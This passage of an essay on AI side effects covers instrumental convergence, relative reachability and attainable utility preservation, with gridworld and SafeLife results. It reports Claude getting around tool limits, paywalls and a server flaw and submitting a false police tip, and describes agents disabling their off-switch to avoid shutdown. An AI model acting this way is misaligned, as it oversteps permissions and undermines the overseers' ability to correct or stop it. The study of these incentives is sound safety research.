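Neither settling one theorem, as Minsky's machine must, nor moving one box, as the robot must, seems to require endless resources, so one might expect premise 3 not to apply to bounded tasks like these. It doesn't apply to the four-state version of the box task. The robot gets a reward of 1 by going straight, which is the most its reward function ever gives, so acquiring more resources couldn't increase its reward.

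The usual reply is that the robot can always seek more certainty. In a real room it might drop the box or misjudge where the far side is. Suppose it succeeds 95% of the time. A spare motor, a second camera or a locked door to keep people out of the way would each raise that figure, and according to premise 2 a small gain is enough. Bostrom's agent that keeps checking whether it has made exactly 32 paperclips follows the same reasoning. The reply is sound if the agent doesn't discount future rewards at all, because waiting then doesn't reduce its reward and any improvement is worth any delay.

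Discounting limits how far this can go. Let p be the chance of success if the robot sets off now, and p′ the chance after k steps of preparation. Setting off now is worth p, and preparing first is worth γᵏ × p′, so preparation pays only if

γᵏ × p′ > p

Since p′ can't be more than 1, preparing can't raise the expected reward once γᵏ is p or less. With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.95, five steps of delay multiply the reward by 0.951 and six multiply it by 0.941, so the robot has a reason to prepare for at most five steps, however much the sixth would help. For a more patient robot, with γ = 0.9999, the limit is 512 steps. The calculation assumes that the robot can't prepare and carry the box at the same time, which might not be true of software that can run many copies of itself.

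The robot might also lose a fight with people. Suppose that winning control of the building would make delivery certain, and that losing would get the robot switched off. Even if the fight took no time, it would be worthwhile only if the robot's chance of winning were above 95%. Otherwise the robot would do better to carry the box across the room.

Much also depends on how the designers write the reward. So far the robot has earned its reward once, at the moment of delivery. Suppose it instead earns 1 for every step that the box spends on the far side, so that the job has no end. With γ = 0.99, a box certain to stay there is worth 100. If there is a one in a thousand chance at each step that somebody takes it away for good, the value drops to about 91. The robot can gain up to about 9 by preventing this, so it has a strong reason to guard the box against people who might want to move it.

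Amodei and colleagues came close to this point when they considered capping an agent's reward. A cap can make strategies with a tiny chance of an enormous reward unattractive. They added that designers might need to cap the total reward and not just the reward per time step. The guarded box is an example of why, because its reward never exceeds 1 in any single step. They also noted that a cap does not stop a cleaning robot from earning its full reward by closing its eyes.

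The difficulty of a task may matter more than whether it is bounded. A robot that already succeeds 95 times in 100 can raise its probability of success by at most 0.05, however many resources it acquires. A machine with one chance in a million of proving a theorem on its present computers could raise its probability by almost 1. Minsky's example can therefore satisfy premise 3, even though the task is only a single proof. Discounting can even make things worse when the problem is hard, because it rewards finishing early, although it also discourages long preparation. Russell's cancer machine, for example, experiments on everyone at once to finish sooner.

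So premise 3 mostly doesn't apply to moving one box, provided that the robot is rewarded only once and is already good at the job. This is limited reassurance, because people have the most to gain from AI on problems they can't yet solve.

### Claude's workarounds

By 2026 there were real cases to compare with the imaginary ones. On October 9 Anthropic, which Amodei and Olah had gone on to co-found, published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The report groups things that Claude had done without authorization into four kinds. It doesn't sort them into by-products and means, but its descriptions are specific enough to try a rough sorting.

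| What Claude did | What this gave it | Nearest comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Submitted a sensitive form on a real website | A completed step in its task | The vase |
| Used URL-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages | Use of the tool beyond those limits | The barrier in front of the vase |
| Worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee | Data that somebody had restricted | The neighbor's eggs |
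| Exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server | Some control over a computer | A small-scale version of premise 3 |

One case of the first kind involved the Philadelphia police. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to invent example tasks on random web pages and carry them out. On July 18 it filled in a form on a police website about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about one of them. The tip was marked as spam and never reached the police, who first learned of it from Anthropic in October.

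If an investigator had wasted a week on the tip, that would have been a by-product, since Claude's task went just as well without it. Claude gained no new ability and had no opponent. The case is weaker evidence for premise 2, because nothing in the account suggests that Claude weighed the harm to an investigation against some small advantage. It may have failed to treat the form as something real people would read. Amodei and colleagues put systems that misjudge unfamiliar surroundings in a separate category, and more careful training can help with such mistakes even when the objective is right.

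The other three kinds are less like the vase. Somebody had set a limit, a fee or an access rule that kept Claude from finishing its task, and Claude got past it in order to finish. Fortune reported that Anthropic describes most of the behavior as "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and "works around a restriction instead of stopping". The box robot did much the same when it pushed the barrier aside. Unlike a vase, a restriction indicates what somebody wants, so these cases contain a little of premise 4, although Claude was getting around rules rather than fighting people who were trying to stop it.

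Whether they also support premise 3 depends on why Claude sought the access. The ability to run commands on a server is useful for many goals, so it is the kind of thing the instrumental convergence thesis is about. But Anthropic defines persistence in terms of getting one blocked task done, whereas premise 3 predicts that an agent will keep collecting access because access is useful in general. In a more serious set of incidents, which Anthropic assessed in September, one model looked for money to buy something it needed for its task, and the company found no evidence of goals beyond the assigned task.

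None of the October cases is relevant to premise 5. Anthropic judged that they had minimal real-world effect and were significantly less severe than the incidents it had reported in July and September. Anthropic was assessing its own product, but it briefed the White House on the cases involving government websites and notified each agency.

Persistence does not require a maximizer either. Training that rewards finished tasks might give a model a habit of finding some way to finish, even if it doesn't compare every possible action to gain the last fraction of reward. Such a model would get around a paywall and stop once it had the data. Fortune reported that Anthropic responded by changing the training to make the behavior less likely.

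## Relative reachability: penalizing lost options

Retraining corrects behavior after somebody has noticed it, while an impact penalty is meant to make an agent avoid damage that its designers haven't thought of. The penalties on the 2016 list couldn't do this reliably, and some gave the robot new incentives to do harm.

In 2018 Krakovna and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind proposed relative reachability, a method that penalizes an agent for the options it destroys. An option here is a state of the world that the agent could still bring about. Breaking a vase destroys many options, because the agent can no longer reach any state in which the vase is whole. They revised the method in 2019.

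At each step the agent receives

r − β × d(s; s′)

where r is the ordinary reward, s is the present state and s′ is the baseline state. The deviation measure d says how far s is from s′, and β sets the weight of the penalty, as μ did in Armstrong and Levinstein's formula. Krakovna and colleagues treated the baseline and the deviation measure as separate choices, and argued that earlier methods had combined them badly.

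Relative reachability uses a penalty instead of a ban because some tasks require irreversible actions. A robot forbidden to do anything irreversible couldn't make an omelette. With a penalty, the large reward for making an omelette can outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs, while the small gain from taking a shortcut doesn't outweigh the penalty for breaking a vase.

### Choosing a baseline

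The simplest baseline is the starting state, which works well as long as only the agent changes the world. Krakovna and colleagues illustrated what goes wrong otherwise with a dish of sushi on a conveyor belt, which a person eats when it reaches the end. Once the sushi is eaten, the agent can't restore it, so the agent is penalized for a change it didn't cause. It can avoid the penalty by taking the sushi off the belt before the person eats it, which they called *interference*.

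Interference could be much more serious than a stolen lunch. On the podcast AXRP (2021), the host relayed Krakovna's warning that such an agent could have a reason to take charge of its surroundings, so that nothing changes and nobody can remove any options. People use things up all the time, so a badly chosen penalty would give the box robot a reason to control them that it didn't have before. Yudkowsky had made a similar objection to Armstrong's proposal in 2012.

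The *inaction baseline* is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. It removes this incentive because the person eats the sushi in that world too. But it creates a different problem when the task is to prevent something. Suppose a vase is about to fall off the end of the belt, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase is a departure from the baseline. After collecting its reward, the agent can return to the baseline by putting the vase back on the belt and letting it break, which is called *offsetting*. Leike and colleagues had already warned in 2017 that an agent might restore the default outcome after reaching its goal.

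The *stepwise inaction baseline*, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli introduced, is the state that would have resulted if the agent had skipped only its last action. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it intact, so the agent can't reduce its penalty by putting it back. The 2019 revision of relative reachability adopted this baseline.

### Counting what the agent can still reach

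The deviation measure depends on how easily the agent can get from one state to another. Krakovna and colleagues wrote this as R(x; y), the reachability of state y from state x. Without discounting, R is the probability that the agent ever gets to y if it follows the best policy for doing so. In a fully predictable world, R is 1 if the agent can reach y and 0 if it can't.

The discounted form also takes account of time:

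R(x; y) = the largest expected value of γᵣᴺ over all policies

Here N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, and γᵣ is a discount factor. With γᵣ = 0.9, a state three steps away has a reachability of 0.729, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. The reachability of y from x equals the optimal value of x for an agent whose only reward is 1 for arriving at y.

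A simple deviation measure, *unreachability*, asks only how hard it is to get back to the baseline:

d(s; s′) = 1 − R(s; s′)

*Relative reachability* asks the same question about every state x, compares the answer with what it would have been from the baseline, and averages the losses:

d(s; s′) = the average over all states x of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The "max" means that a state counts only if it has become harder to reach.

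These formulas show when the agent has an incentive to offset. Under the inaction baseline, the vase it rescued would be broken by now. The agent can still break the vase, so undiscounted reachability is 1 and there is no penalty for having saved it. With discounting, if breaking the vase would take three steps, the state with the broken vase is 0.271 less reachable than it would have been by default. The resulting penalty is small, but it applies at every step until the vase breaks. A plain distance between states has the same fault to a greater degree, because it penalizes preventing an accident as much as causing one.

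A small example shows how the two measures differ. A robot can stand on either side of a room that contains two vases, each intact or broken, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states. The robot can move freely between the sides and can break vases but not repair them. Both vases start intact, and nothing would change if the robot did nothing, so all eight states are reachable from the baseline.

| What the robot has done | States it can still reach | Unreachability | Relative reachability |
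| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walked across the room | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Broken one vase | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Broken both vases | 2 | 1 | 0.75 |

Krakovna and colleagues objected that an unreachability penalty is the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Once a robot has broken one of two vases, the penalty is already at its maximum, so the robot has no reason to spare the other. The penalty also fails whenever the task itself requires something irreversible, because the agent can then do further damage without increasing it. Under relative reachability, breaking the second vase increases the penalty by 0.25.

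But each further vase adds only half as much as the one before. If the robot breaks k vases, it can still reach one in every 2ᵏ of the original states, so the measure comes to

1 − 2⁻ᵏ

The third vase adds 0.125 to the penalty, the tenth adds about 0.001, and the hundredth adds too little to matter. The total penalty for a hundred vases is therefore larger than the penalty for one, but less than twice as large.

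The penalty can also never exceed 1, since it averages numbers between 0 and 1. If the agent incurs it at every step, the discounted total is at most β/(1 − γ), or 10β when γ = 0.9. A large enough task reward will therefore outweigh the penalty for any amount of destruction. On AXRP, Krakovna gave the example of a machine that turns the Earth into paperclips. Relative reachability would penalize the loss of the Earth, but if the machine's reward for paperclips had no upper limit, it could still exceed the penalty.

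Designers could cap the reward or raise β, but either remedy can interfere with ordinary work, as the omelette example shows. Suppose the omelette earns a reward of 1, a detour around a vase reduces the reward by 0.1, and the penalty is applied once, at the end. Making the omelette from one egg incurs a penalty of 0.5β, and breaking the vase adds 0.25β. With any β between 0.4 and 1.8, the agent makes the omelette and avoids the vase. With three eggs, the penalty for the omelette is 0.875β, and breaking the vase adds only 0.0625β. The detour is now worthwhile only if β is above 1.6, but the agent stops making omelettes once β is above about 1.07, so no value of β produces both an omelette and an intact vase.

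### Sushi, Vase and Box

Krakovna and colleagues tested combinations of baseline and deviation measure in three small gridworlds. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes using Q-learning, with its estimates stored in a table. The researchers tried a grid of values for β and averaged the results over 20 random seeds. They scaled the scores so that the best safe behavior scored 1 and the unsafe behavior scored 0.

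In *Box*, an environment from Leike and colleagues, a box blocks the way to the goal. Before scaling, the short route earns a visible reward of 45 but pushes the box into a corner, which lowers the hidden score to 35. The longer route pushes the box to the right and earns 43 for both visible reward and hidden score. On either route, the agent ends up on the far side of the box and can't restore the exact starting arrangement. The unreachability penalty, measured against the starting state, is therefore 1 on both routes, so an agent with that penalty takes the short one and gets a scaled score near 0. Relative reachability gives a larger penalty when the box is stuck for good than when it can still move to many places, so an agent with this penalty pushes the box to the right and gets a scaled score close to 1.

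In the 2018 experiments, which used five runs instead of 20 and added up the lost states instead of averaging them, relative reachability gave the safe result for values of β from 0.05 to 2. None of the other penalties in that comparison did so at any value. One of them measured the distance between states and penalized pushing the box down as much as pushing it right. This penalty kept applying until the agent reached the goal, so the agent took the short route.

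In *Sushi*, relative reachability with the starting-state baseline made the agent push the dish off the belt and score near 0. With either inaction baseline, the agent left it there. The unreachability penalty with the starting-state baseline also avoided interference, but only because the belt never carries the sushi back to where it began. The starting state is therefore out of reach whatever the agent does, and a constant penalty doesn't affect its choices. Krakovna later described this as an artifact of the gridworld.

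*Vase* tests for offsetting. With the inaction baseline and discounted reachability, the agent took the vase off the belt, collected its reward and put the vase back. The stepwise baseline removed the agent's reason to put it back. Krakovna recalled on AXRP that in an early version of the environment, the agent pushed the vase on and off the belt repeatedly to collect the reward each time. She fixed this by arranging the belt so that the agent could never catch up with a vase it had put back. By 2021 she had become less enthusiastic about the test because the reward was badly designed in the first place.

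These results are good evidence that the definitions work as intended, and that details such as the baseline can reverse an agent's behavior. They are weaker evidence that the method prevents side effects in general. Krakovna and colleagues designed Sushi and Vase to show problems they already had in mind, and each environment has only one thing the agent can spoil. They also computed the penalties in the 2018 experiments with full knowledge of the environment, which a household robot wouldn't have.

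### The open door and future tasks

The stepwise baseline can miss delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it lands, the baseline already includes its fall. The usual remedy is an *inaction rollout*, a simulation of what follows if the agent does nothing from then on. The penalty compares a rollout that starts after the agent's action with one that starts from the baseline, so it counts the broken vase as soon as the agent lets go.

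This method doesn't prevent every side effect. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that has to open the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase in the house. The rollout predicts this, so the agent is penalized for the vase as soon as it opens the door. Closing the door afterwards doesn't cancel that penalty, because the open door is now the default. Closing the door is a form of offsetting that the owner would want.

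The same paper justifies penalizing lost options by arguing that side effects matter because people may want something else done later in the same environment, such as putting flowers in the vase. The method adds a hypothetical future task after the present one, with a goal state drawn at random. The agent gets an extra reward of γ raised to the larger of n, the number of steps it would need to reach that goal, and n′, the number it would have needed from the baseline. Breaking the vase makes n infinite for every task that needs the vase, so the agent loses the reward for those tasks. If a person eats the sushi in the baseline, n′ is infinite for tasks that need the sushi, so the agent gains nothing by saving it. In a predictable environment, this method produces the same incentives as discounted relative reachability.

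Krakovna and colleagues also defined a formal condition for avoiding interference. If the task reward is zero, following the baseline policy should be optimal, so an agent with no task should leave the sushi where it is. They proved that their method meets this condition in environments without randomness, as long as the baseline runs from the start of the episode. Randomness makes the condition harder to meet. If a visitor knocks over a vase 10% of the time, the agent should allow the accident in those cases and keep the vase intact in the rest, but it can't tell which case it is in from an average over both.

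The future-task experiments also give some idea of how the approach scales. In one environment, an agent collected coins with boxes in its way. With two boxes, an ordinary agent caused two side effects per episode, and an agent using an exact version of the method caused none. An agent using a small neural network to estimate the reward, instead of computing it exactly, averaged 0.53. With three boxes, the exact version ran out of memory. The agent using the network averaged 1.04 side effects, and the ordinary agent averaged three.

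By 2021 Krakovna no longer thought the stepwise baseline was the best choice. She preferred to measure from the start of the episode and prevent harmful offsetting through the task reward, such as by rewarding every step on which the vase is intact. This bears directly on the argument about power, because an agent that keeps earning rewards after finishing its task has a new incentive to prevent people from shutting it down, like the robot that guards its delivered box. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) pointed out this problem in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* and concluded that the field needed a new baseline. Krakovna agreed that all the existing ones were unsatisfying.

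### From grids to rooms

Krakovna and colleagues acknowledged that nobody could compute their measure as written outside a gridworld, because it needs the reachability of every state from every other. A room with 30 objects, each intact or broken, already has more than a billion states and more than a billion billion pairs. They suggested using a representative sample of states instead. An agent that is still learning would also receive no penalty for cutting off states it doesn't yet know about, so it could break things during training.

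Someone also has to decide what doing nothing means, as with the robot that might drop a heavy box. For a car on a highway, it probably means a crash. Krakovna and colleagues noted that an agent compared with this baseline wouldn't be penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because few states are reachable from a wreck anyway. A policy of driving smoothly along the road would be a better baseline, but it works only for driving. Inaction rollouts can also make a harmless action look dangerous. Lindner and colleagues gave the example of a jump, which looks dangerous because the simulated agent does nothing to prepare for landing.

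The standard form gives every state equal weight. A state in which a child is safe counts no more than one in which a chair is upright, and a room with many movable chairs has a great many states that differ only in where the chairs are. The designer could give each state its own weight, perhaps learned from human feedback. On AXRP, Krakovna also suggested describing the world as coarsely as possible while keeping the differences that people care about. Leaving the eggs out of the description would solve the omelette problem above, because the penalty for breaking the vase would again be half of β.

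Both remedies require some of the work that an impact penalty was supposed to save. Krakovna thought it was probably impossible to build a useful measure that ignores human values altogether. In an example she cited from Armstrong, a robot knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. This matters only if the water was special, which the robot can't tell from the physics alone. She still saw an advantage in keeping the penalty separate from the rest of the reward, because people might find it easier to interpret.

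Language-model agents can also lose options without visibly changing anything. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) studies "trap reads", in which an agent looks something up and so loses the chance to make a change it needs. A reachability penalty would count this loss only if the state description included what the agent had already read.

### Options gained

Relative reachability penalizes the agent for destroying options but, in its standard form, not for gaining them. If a robot picks up a key, the rooms behind a locked door may become quicker to reach, but the "max" in the formula counts that gain as zero. Without discounting, if the robot could have fetched the key at any time, picking it up doesn't change reachability at all, because the rooms were already reachable from the baseline.

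The penalty also counts only the agent's own options. If the robot locks both vases in a cupboard and keeps the only key, it can still bring about every arrangement it could before, so the undiscounted penalty is zero, even though the owner can no longer get at the vases. Something like this happened in the 2018 version of Sushi. The agent with the inaction baseline occasionally pushed the dish off the belt by accident while exploring, and then had no incentive to put it back. The person had lost a meal, but the agent could still reach all the states that would have been available if it had done nothing.

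*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) likewise averages only the negative changes, whereas the penalty Turner and his co-authors proposed in 2019 also counts gains. The difference matters most for an agent that acquires resources. Relative reachability would penalize it for burning fuel or demolishing a hospital, since it couldn't undo either, but not for collecting passwords, spare motors and keys, provided it broke nothing in the process.

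## Attainable utility preservation: penalizing changes in what the agent could achieve

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalizes an agent for changing what it could achieve, whether it gains options by collecting keys or loses them by breaking vases. Turner and colleagues proposed it in 2019. They thought of writing a reward function as a game with many rounds. In each round, the designers supply a reward function, the agent optimizes it, and the designers correct the function after seeing what went wrong.

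If a factory robot goes to the wrong place, its designers can correct its reward function and lose little. If it breaks an expensive machine, the correction comes too late, because the robot can no longer do well at any goal that needs the machine. The agent should therefore stay able to pursue the correct goal, even though nobody has written that goal down yet. Turner and his co-authors bet that an agent that stays able to pursue arbitrary goals will usually stay able to pursue the correct one. Everyday life suggests this, since someone who goes hiking will take longer to reach the airport, whatever the reason for the flight.

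### The penalty step by step

The designers first choose a set of *auxiliary reward functions*. The agent never collects these rewards. For each one, it only learns how well it could do if it pursued that goal from now on, using the same Q-learning updates as for its real task. The penalty for taking action a in state s is

Penalty(s, a) = the sum over all auxiliary goals i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op)|

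The vertical bars denote absolute value, so a gain counts as much as a loss. With this stepwise inaction baseline, doing nothing always has a penalty of zero.

The size of the penalty so far depends on the units of the auxiliary rewards, which are arbitrary. AUP therefore divides it by a scaling term, for which one choice is

Scale(s) = the sum over all auxiliary goals i of Qᵢ(s, no-op)

This version requires positive auxiliary rewards. The designers could also divide by the penalty for some mild action. The agent then optimizes

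R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

where R is the reward for the real task and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Turner and his co-authors suggested reading λ loosely as the designers' suspicion that R is wrong.

In the box task, for example, suppose the only auxiliary goal is to deliver the box with the vase intact, and γ = 0.9.

| Action | Auxiliary Q-value | Q-value of waiting instead | Penalty | Penalty / Scale |
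| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Go straight from Start | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Go around from Start | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Deliver from Halfway | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.11 |

With the penalty, going straight is worth 1 − λ. Going around incurs two small penalties, the second discounted, and is worth 0.9 − 0.21λ. The robot goes around if λ is between about 0.13 and 4.3. At lower values it breaks the vase, and at higher values it never moves. Both small penalties are for gains, because each step of the detour leaves the robot closer to the auxiliary goal than waiting would.

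Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, proved a limit on what such ordinary moves can cost. Suppose the agent can get from one state to another and back with certainty, the longer of the two trips takes k steps, and auxiliary rewards lie between 0 and 1. The attainable utility of any goal then differs between the two states by at most

(1 − γᵏ) / (1 − γ)

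With γ = 0.996 and k = 10, the limit is about 9.8, while the most an agent could collect is 250. A robot therefore receives only a small penalty for pushing a crate aside if it can soon push the crate back. The limit doesn't apply if the robot wedges the crate in a corner.

### Relative reachability as a special case

The discounted reachability of a state is the attainable utility of a goal that rewards only the first arrival at that state. If the designers choose one such goal for each state, count only decreases in attainable utility and average them, AUP's penalty becomes relative reachability.

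Krakovna and colleagues wrote both measures as cases of one formula:

d(s; s′) = the sum over x of wₓ × f(Vₓ(s′) − Vₓ(s))

Here x runs over the goals, wₓ is the weight of each goal, Vₓ is its attainable utility, and f determines how a difference counts toward the penalty. Relative reachability uses f(d) = max(d, 0), and AUP uses f(d) = |d|. Designers can choose f independently of the goals, so they can also penalize gains in reachability or ignore gains in attainable utility. Both research groups tested such combinations.

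AUP is easier to compute than relative reachability, which needs a value for every pair of states. AUP needs only one Q-function for each auxiliary goal. Designers can also choose auxiliary goals relevant to the agent's task. Turner and colleagues imagined, but did not test, training a robot to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets, and keeping the Q-functions it had learned. On a more ambitious task, the robot would incur penalties for disturbing vases, making messes or interfering with the widget equipment, even though nobody had listed those side effects.

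### Why gains count

The game requires that the designers stay able to make corrections, which is a reason to penalize gains even though nobody minds if an agent becomes better at the correct goal. Suppose the designers are about to switch off a faulty robot, and some auxiliary goal is worth 10 to a robot that keeps running and 0 to one that is off. If the robot does nothing, its attainable utility falls to 0. If it hides in the factory, its attainable utility stays at 10, which is a gain of 10 compared with doing nothing.

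A penalty only on losses would not discourage hiding, because hiding gives the robot an attainable utility of 10, which is above the baseline of 0. AUP penalizes the absolute difference of 10, so the robot has a reason to accept shutdown. It has no reason to seek shutdown when nobody is about to switch it off, because the baseline is then 10 and shutting itself down would also incur a penalty of 10.

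Krakovna and colleagues pointed out that penalizing gains can discourage useful work. A robot that clears a blocked corridor can reach the rooms beyond it sooner, which helps with many goals. AUP may penalize the robot as much for clearing the corridor as for blocking it.

### Five gridworlds

Turner and colleagues compared versions of AUP in five gridworlds, each with one side effect to avoid:

- In *Options*, as in Box, the agent should not push a crate into a corner.
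- In *Damage*, a person paces across the route, and bumping into them removes them from the grid.
- In *Correction*, the agent will be off after two steps unless it first disables the off-switch.
- In *Offset*, as in Vase, the agent should not put a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt.
- In *Interference*, a pallet is on its way to a person, and the agent should not block it.

The agent earned a reward of 1 for completing its task and lost 2 points on a hidden score for causing the side effect. An episode lasted at most 20 steps. In each trial, the researchers drew 30 auxiliary reward functions at random, each giving every state a reward between 0 and 1. The agent explored at random for 4,000 episodes, then mostly followed its best estimates for another 2,000. The researchers set γ = 0.996 and λ = 0.67.

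This learning agent, called model-free AUP, compared each action with doing nothing for one step. The other versions of AUP used its learned Q-values but planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the environment. "Standard" in the table is an ordinary Q-learning agent without a penalty.

| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
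| AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Standard | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Model-free AUP | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |

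The last row bears most directly on whether the vase problem contains the premise about power. In these small worlds at least, penalizing only losses prevented the damage in Options and Damage and created no new bad incentive in Offset or Interference, but it didn't stop the agent from disabling its off-switch. The agent left the switch alone only when the researchers penalized gains as well.

Passing Correction means giving up the task, since an agent that leaves the switch alone is shut off before it reaches the goal. Model-free AUP failed because it compares disabling the switch now with waiting one step, and the effect of disabling comes a step too late for that comparison. An agent that waits one step can still disable the switch on the next, and for most auxiliary goals doing so would be best. The Q-value of waiting includes this plan, so it is almost as high as the Q-value of disabling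 the switch now.

Turner and his co-authors illustrated the problem with an auxiliary goal that earns 1 for every step the agent stays on. They put the penalty for disabling the off-switch at 1. Comparing against actual shutdown would have given a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 when γ = 0.996.

The planning version of AUP fixes this with inaction rollouts that run until step nine. By then the agent is still on if it disabled the switch and off if it did nothing, so how well it could achieve each auxiliary goal differs greatly between the two cases. The fix needs a model that predicts the shutdown, and these agents had a perfect model.

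The comparison with relative reachability is better evidence about the design choices than about the auxiliary goals. Relative reachability failed Offset because it used the inaction baseline and failed Correction because it ignored gains. Turner and his co-authors expected it to pass all five tests with the stepwise baseline and absolute differences, but they didn't run that version.

The scaling term also made λ easier to set. When the agent reaches the goal, the episode ends and every auxiliary Q-value falls to zero. The unscaled penalty then equals the scale, so reaching the goal is worth 1 − λ in any of these environments, and an agent with λ above 1 never reaches it. Designers could start with λ above 1 and lower it until the agent became useful. Armstrong and Levinstein had feared that the first useful setting for a powerful AI might already be dangerous. An experiment with a few dozen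 states can't rule that out.

### A second test of the off-switch

Krakovna and colleagues ran their own agents in the off-switch environment. With the inaction baseline, under both relative reachability and attainable utility, the agent disabled the switch when the penalty counted only losses and left it alone when the penalty counted absolute differences. This supports the explanation in terms of gains, since the result didn't depend on which goals the researchers used.

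Other details did matter. With the starting-state baseline, all of Krakovna's agents left the switch alone, even those penalized only for losses. She and her co-authors thought this was probably because disabling the switch is irreversible. In the 2019 experiments, however, an AUP agent with the same baseline had disabled it. Krakovna and her co-authors had no result for the stepwise baseline, because their method of simulating inaction assumed a predictable environment, which this one wasn't.

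Their result for absolute differences didn't carry over to an older gridworld about interruption either. In that gridworld, an interrupted agent gets stuck in place and the episode continues, whereas in the off-switch environment the episode ends. Whether an agent accepts shutdown could therefore depend on how a programmer represented being off. The designers of a real robot would have to make sure that its model represented shutdown as a loss of nearly all its abilities.

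### Five random goals

Turner and colleagues found in 2019 that, surprisingly, the method worked with random auxiliary goals. They used 30 by default, but five were enough. They reasoned that if attainable utilities were unrelated across goals, a designer would have to draw an enormous number of random reward functions before finding one that resembled "don't have side effects". They took the result as evidence that attainable utilities are correlated, so that whatever makes an agent less able to achieve one goal tends to make it less able to achieve others.

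That idea is close to the instrumental convergence thesis, since on both views some changes help an agent whatever it wants. Avoiding being switched off is the clearest case in the five gridworlds, because being switched off reduces the attainable utility of every auxiliary goal to zero.

But random goals can work in a small world even if they have little connection to each other. In the room from the discussion of relative reachability, a robot can stand on either side and each of two vases is intact or broken, which makes eight states. If each goal gives every state a random reward between 0 and 1 per step, and the robot is so patient that walking time hardly matters, then a goal's attainable utility, averaged per step, is the highest reward among the states the robot can reach.

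With all eight states available, the best reward averages 8/9, or about 0.89. If the robot breaks a vase, four states remain and the average falls to 4/5, or 0.8. For a random goal, there is a 50% chance that the best state had that vase intact, in which case the robot does worse at the goal. With five random goals, the chance that the robot does no worse at any of them is 1 in 32.

The same calculation suggests that the method would weaken in a larger world. With ten vases there are 2,048 states, and breaking one vase lowers the average best reward only from 0.9995 to 0.9990. The best achievable reward still falls for about half of the random goals, but only slightly, because one of the remaining states is nearly always almost as good. People's goals are often less flexible. Someone who wants to keep their grandmother's vase may not care how many other arrangements of the room are still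 possible.

In his dissertation, Turner kept the comparison with an enormous number of random goals but dropped the sentence saying that the result supports a correlation.

### From gridworlds to SafeLife

A much larger test came from SafeLife, a set of environments based on Conway's Game of Life. In that game, each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbors are alive, and simple patterns can grow into chaotic ones. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), by Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley, adds an agent that moves through the grid and can create or destroy cells next to it. Wainwright and Eckersley wrote that relative reachability and AUP both needed further research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments.

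Turner and colleagues tried AUP there the following year. In three of their four tasks, the agent earned reward for maintaining gray cells in marked areas, and in the fourth for removing red cells. Green cells didn't affect its reward. The side-effect score measured how much the arrangement of green cells at the end of an episode differed from what it would have been without the agent. Disturbing one green pattern typically added about 4 to the score.

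A SafeLife level has billions of states, so the researchers couldn't give each state its own random reward and expect the agent to learn the Q-values. Instead, they let the agent act at random for 100,000 steps and trained an autoencoder on what it saw. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. This one compressed the agent's view of the world to a single number, which became the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning the Q-values for that reward. In the usual set-up, it then trained for 3.9 million steps on its real task with the penalty, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

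The main comparison was with an agent trained by PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, without any penalty. The AUP agent used PPO too.

| Task | AUP's reward compared with PPO's | AUP's side effects as a share of PPO's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gray cells, easy version | Higher | 27.8% |
| Gray cells, more green cells nearby | Lower | 63% |
| Gray cells, new cells appearing at random | 111% of PPO's | 39% |
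| Red cells | About the same | About 75% |

Wainwright and Eckersley had speculated that avoiding side effects must make an agent worse at its task. The first and third rows are counterexamples for agents that are still learning. Turner and his co-authors suspected that the penalty also guided the agent toward the reward, though they couldn't say why a penalty with no information about the task would do that.

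An agent with a cruder penalty, based on how much the grid differed from its starting state, caused fewer side effects than the AUP agent in the second and fourth tasks, but it earned less reward. When little in the grid changes on its own, the cruder penalty comes close to measuring disturbed green cells directly. In the task where cells appeared at random, the agent with this penalty wandered around and usually earned no reward.

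The size of AUP's advantage was uncertain. When the researchers varied AUP's settings on the easy task, the default version earned 98% of PPO's reward and caused just over half of PPO's side effects, a much smaller reduction than the table shows. The results also depended on which levels the computer had generated. With a large enough λ, the agent stopped moving.

They also had trouble explaining why one auxiliary goal worked so well when the much smaller Options gridworld had needed about five. They again suggested that attainable utilities are strongly correlated across goals. But four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than one, which surprised them. If correlation were the whole explanation, the extra goals should have been redundant.

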